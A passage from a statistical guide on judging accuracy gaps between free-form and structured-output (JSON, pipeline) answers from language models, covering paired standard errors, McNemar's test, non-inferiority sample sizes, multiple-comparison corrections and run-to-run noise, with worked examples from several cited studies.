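SE of the gap = √(SE_free² + SE_pipeline²),

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap. Applied to the two differences that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found on 1,200 questions, this gives:

| Accuracies compared | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
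|---|---|---|---|
| 86.0% and 81.8% | 4.2 points | 1.5 | 4.2 ± 2.9 (1.3 to 7.1) |
| 86.0% and 85.6% | 0.4 points | 1.4 | 0.4 ± 2.8 (−2.4 to 3.2) |

The 4.2-point loss is probably real, though its true size could be from about 1 to 7 points. The 0.4-point gap is too small to show whether accuracy fell or rose, since the data fit a loss of 3 points about as well as a gain of 2.

### Counting only the disagreements

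These intervals treat the two sets of answers as independent, but both methods answered the same questions. A question that is hard for one method is usually hard for the other, so much of the random variation from which questions were sampled cancels out of the accuracy gap. A paired analysis accounts for this by comparing the two answers to each question.

Let b be the number of questions that only free-form reasoning gets right, and c the number that only the pipeline gets right. The gap is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

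paired SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Fan's results for Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 AIME problems show how this works:

| | JSON right | JSON wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form right | 118 | 10 |
| Free-form wrong | 3 | 2 |

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the 13 problems on which the two formats disagree. If the format made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test asks how often 13 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 3. The answer, called the p-value, is 9%, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 5%. For larger counts, they often use the approximation in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026),

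χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

which is significant at the 5% level above 3.84. Here it is 36 / 13, or 2.8. The software library *evalci* (2026) switches to the exact coin-toss calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. That is sensible, because the paired standard error gives an interval here of 5.3 ± 5.2 points, which just excludes zero although the exact test isn't significant.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues published accuracies but not b and c. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the variance of the paired difference on a question is usually close to p × (1 − p), the variance of one model's score. By that rule, pairing would narrow both intervals to about ±2.0 points. Two prompts for the same model may agree more often than two models do, which would narrow the intervals further.

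The published scores also limit what b and c could be. The 4.2-point gap is a net difference of 51 questions. Chain-of-thought got 168 wrong and factored decomposition got 219 wrong, so they disagreed on at most 387. Even with 387 disagreements, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.01. The 0.4-point gap is a net difference of five questions. If those five were the only disagreements, the p-value would still be 0.06, so no values of b and c could make this gap significant.

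### Showing that a constraint costs little

A non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no gap, because a test with too few questions can easily miss a real one. Fan also tested Opus 4.7 on 500 maths problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The model solved 41 problems only with free-form reasoning and 40 only with JSON, giving a p-value of 1.0. But the 95% interval for JSON's effect on accuracy runs from a gain of 3.3 points to a loss of 3.7. The data are consistent with no effect, but also quite compatible with a 2-point loss.

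A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before the experiment, the researchers choose a margin m, the smallest loss that would matter to them. They start from the assumption that the constraint costs at least m, and reject it only if

measured gap + 1.645 × SE < m.

Using 1.645 makes this a one-sided test at the 5% level, so a constraint whose true effect is to lower accuracy by m points will pass only 5% of the time. The test is one-sided because it would not be a problem if the pipeline were more accurate.

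The required number of questions follows from this rule. If the true gap is zero, the measured gap will fall below 0.842 standard errors 80% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing (the test's power), m therefore has to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. When the true gap is zero, the paired standard error is √(d / n), where d is the share of questions on which the systems disagree. So

n = 2.487² × d / m².

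With 10% disagreement and a one-point margin, n is 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.01², or about 6,200 questions. Other cases are:

| Loss to rule out | 5% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,100 | 6,200 | 12,400 |
| 2 points | 770 | 1,550 | 3,100 |
| 3 points | 340 | 690 | 1,370 |
| 5 points | 120 | 250 | 490 |

These numbers are optimistic because they assume that the constraint doesn't lower accuracy at all. If it lowers accuracy by half a point, ruling out a one-point loss at 10% disagreement takes about 24,700 questions. Disagreement can also be higher than 10%, as on Humanity's Last Exam, where it was 16%. Ruling out a one-point loss there would take about 10,000 questions, 20 times as many as Fan used, even if the constraint had no effect on accuracy.

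*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses the same formula to plan tests of whether a compressed model is equivalent to the original. The formula's 6,200 questions give only about 60% power for this, because showing equivalence means ruling out a difference in either direction, so both one-sided tests have to pass. Reaching 80% would take about 8,600 questions. Planning is still a real problem, since none of the 16 published claims Singh audited that a compressed model matched its original had stated a margin in advance.

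The choice of equivalence margin matters as much as the test. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points to check that models do about equally well in both languages. Four models showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points and still counted as equivalent. A margin that wide may be reasonable for matching broad difficulty levels, but few people would call a constraint harmless if it lowered accuracy by nearly 5 points. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses a 2-point margin on 1,037 questions and reports no equivalence test for a separate 77-question exam, where a single question is worth 1.3 points.

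### No effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported the best-known finding of no effect in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*. They compared GPT-4o's answers in ordinary text with its answers in JSON, XML and YAML on eight test sets, and reported no causal impact of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Their prompts were well matched. They asked every question under five instructions, which told the model to act as a suitable expert, a chef, a detective, a judge or an artist. They ran McNemar's test for each instruction and combined the p-values.

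The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons (eight test sets and three formats), each judged at both the 5% and 10% significance levels. Two comparisons were significant at 5% and three at 10%. If format never mattered, chance alone would produce about one at 5% and two at 10%. One of the three significant at 10% was an improvement, from 94.0% in text to 97.7% in YAML on Last Letter.

So the results are consistent with format having no effect on GPT-4o. Whether they rule out a modest effect depends on the number of questions. The table shows the smallest gap that the tests had an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level, if the formats disagreed on 10% of questions. The last column assumes that pooling the five instructions helped as much as it could with a correlation of 0.3 between tests, the value the researchers used.

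| Test set | Questions | One instruction | Five instructions, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpsEval (computer network faults) | 40 | 14 points | 9 points |
| Last Letter | 150 | 7 points | 5 points |
| GSM8K, Shuffled Objects, XCodeEval (code) | 200 each | 6 points | 4 points |
| Two sets on credit decisions | 1,782 each | 2 points | 1.4 points |

On OpsEval, GPT-4o scored 25.0% in text and 33.0% in JSON. Yuan and colleagues classed this as no effect ("independence") because the p-value was 0.179. An 8-point difference on 40 questions may well be chance, but it is hardly evidence that format doesn't matter. Only the two credit sets were large enough to detect a gap of about 2 points. On one of these, GPT-4o scored about 48% on yes-or-no questions, roughly what guessing would give, so it may have had little reasoning accuracy that a format could reduce.

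The study could detect smaller gaps where results rarely differed between formats. On Shuffled Objects, it detected a drop for GPT-4o from 99.2% to 96.5% in JSON. GPT-4.1 dropped much more on that test, from 98.5% to 85.9%, so the main result doesn't extend even to the next model from the same company. For GPT-4o, the results make large losses unlikely on most of these tests, but the study could easily have missed a loss of 2 or 3 points.

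### Variation that more questions won't remove

A model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang calls this variation "prediction noise" and the variation from the choice of questions "data noise". Averaging several replies per question reduces prediction noise, which is usually the larger of the two in a paired comparison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired test. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this threshold to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

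The replies to each question need to be averaged before calculating a standard error, however, because ten replies to one question don't count as ten separate questions. The same caution applies to related questions, such as several about one passage or many versions of one maths problem. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably remove prediction noise. Yuan and colleagues set it to zero and ran one of the credit sets twice. With the standard instruction, GPT-4o's average accuracy over text and XML was 77.2% the first time and 72.6% the second, on the same 1,782 questions. In one of Fan's runs on MATH-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 points higher in JSON than in prose, but over three runs it scored 0.6 points lower in JSON.

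Prompt wording and exemplars add variation that a larger test can't reduce. Suppose the true gap varies from one set of exemplars to another with a standard deviation of τ, and a team averages its results over J sets. Then, roughly,

total SE = √(d / n + τ² / J).

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used one set of 14 exemplar questions. If τ, the standard deviation of the gap across exemplar sets, were 3 points, the interval around their 4.2-point gap would be about ±6.2 instead of ±2.0, and would include zero. Using ten times as many test questions would narrow it only to ±5.9, whereas using five exemplar sets would narrow it to ±3.3. Nobody has measured τ for their prompts. The ±2.0 interval therefore describes the gap with those particular exemplars, and is only weak evidence about isolated subquestions in general.

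A model update is harder to account for than sampling error, because it may change every later result. Sonnet's score with Fan's full JSON schema fell from 93% to about 60%, a drop much larger than the sampling error of about ±5 points around the original score.

### Many tests at once

With 24 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.002. None of Yuan and colleagues' 24 comparisons for GPT-4o has a p-value that low. Holm's method, which *IRTIQA* (2026) applies within each group of related tests, gives the same protection against false positives but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until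 a p-value is above its threshold.

When testing dozens of models, researchers may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among flagged results. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) controls it at 10% and flags six of the 44 models as changing their answers when asked for a structured format.

These corrections protect against claiming an effect that isn't there, but not against wrongly claiming that there is none, because a stricter threshold makes a non-significant result more likely. A team that wants to call a constraint harmless on 24 test sets should run 24 non-inferiority tests and correct those for multiple comparisons.

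Lee and colleagues ran 144 tests without correcting for multiple comparisons and found 76 significant effects, 72 of them losses in accuracy. Chance alone would produce about seven, so their general finding holds, though some of the individual results may not. The tests also share free-form baselines, so one unlucky baseline run could shift the gap for every format compared with it.

Choosing which results to combine is another way of running many tests. Fan pooled Opus 4.7's results on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, neither significant alone, and got a p-value of 0.024. Adding Humanity's Last Exam raised it to 0.17. Fan argues that format effects disappear on questions that are too hard for the model. Fan also labels the pooled test exploratory, which is right because a reader can't tell how many other combinations would have looked as reasonable.

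### Points and percentages

A relative gain can make a difference of a few questions look like a large effect. If a pipeline scores 99% on 200 questions and free-form reasoning scores 98%, the pipeline makes half as many errors, but the difference is 1 percentage point, or two questions.

Ratios of differences are even less stable. Fan measures how much of the accuracy lost to JSON a model recovers by reasoning first and formatting afterwards:

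recovery = (reason-first accuracy − JSON accuracy) / (free-form accuracy − JSON accuracy).

For GPT-4o the three accuracies were 58.3%, 42.0% and 53.0%, so the recovery was 148%. When the loss in the denominator is close to zero, one or two more correct or incorrect answers can change the recovery by hundreds of percentage points or reverse its sign.

Non-inferiority margins have the same ambiguity. "Within 1%" of a 60% baseline could mean 1 percentage point or, if the margin is relative, 0.6 points, and ruling out the smaller loss takes nearly three times as many questions.
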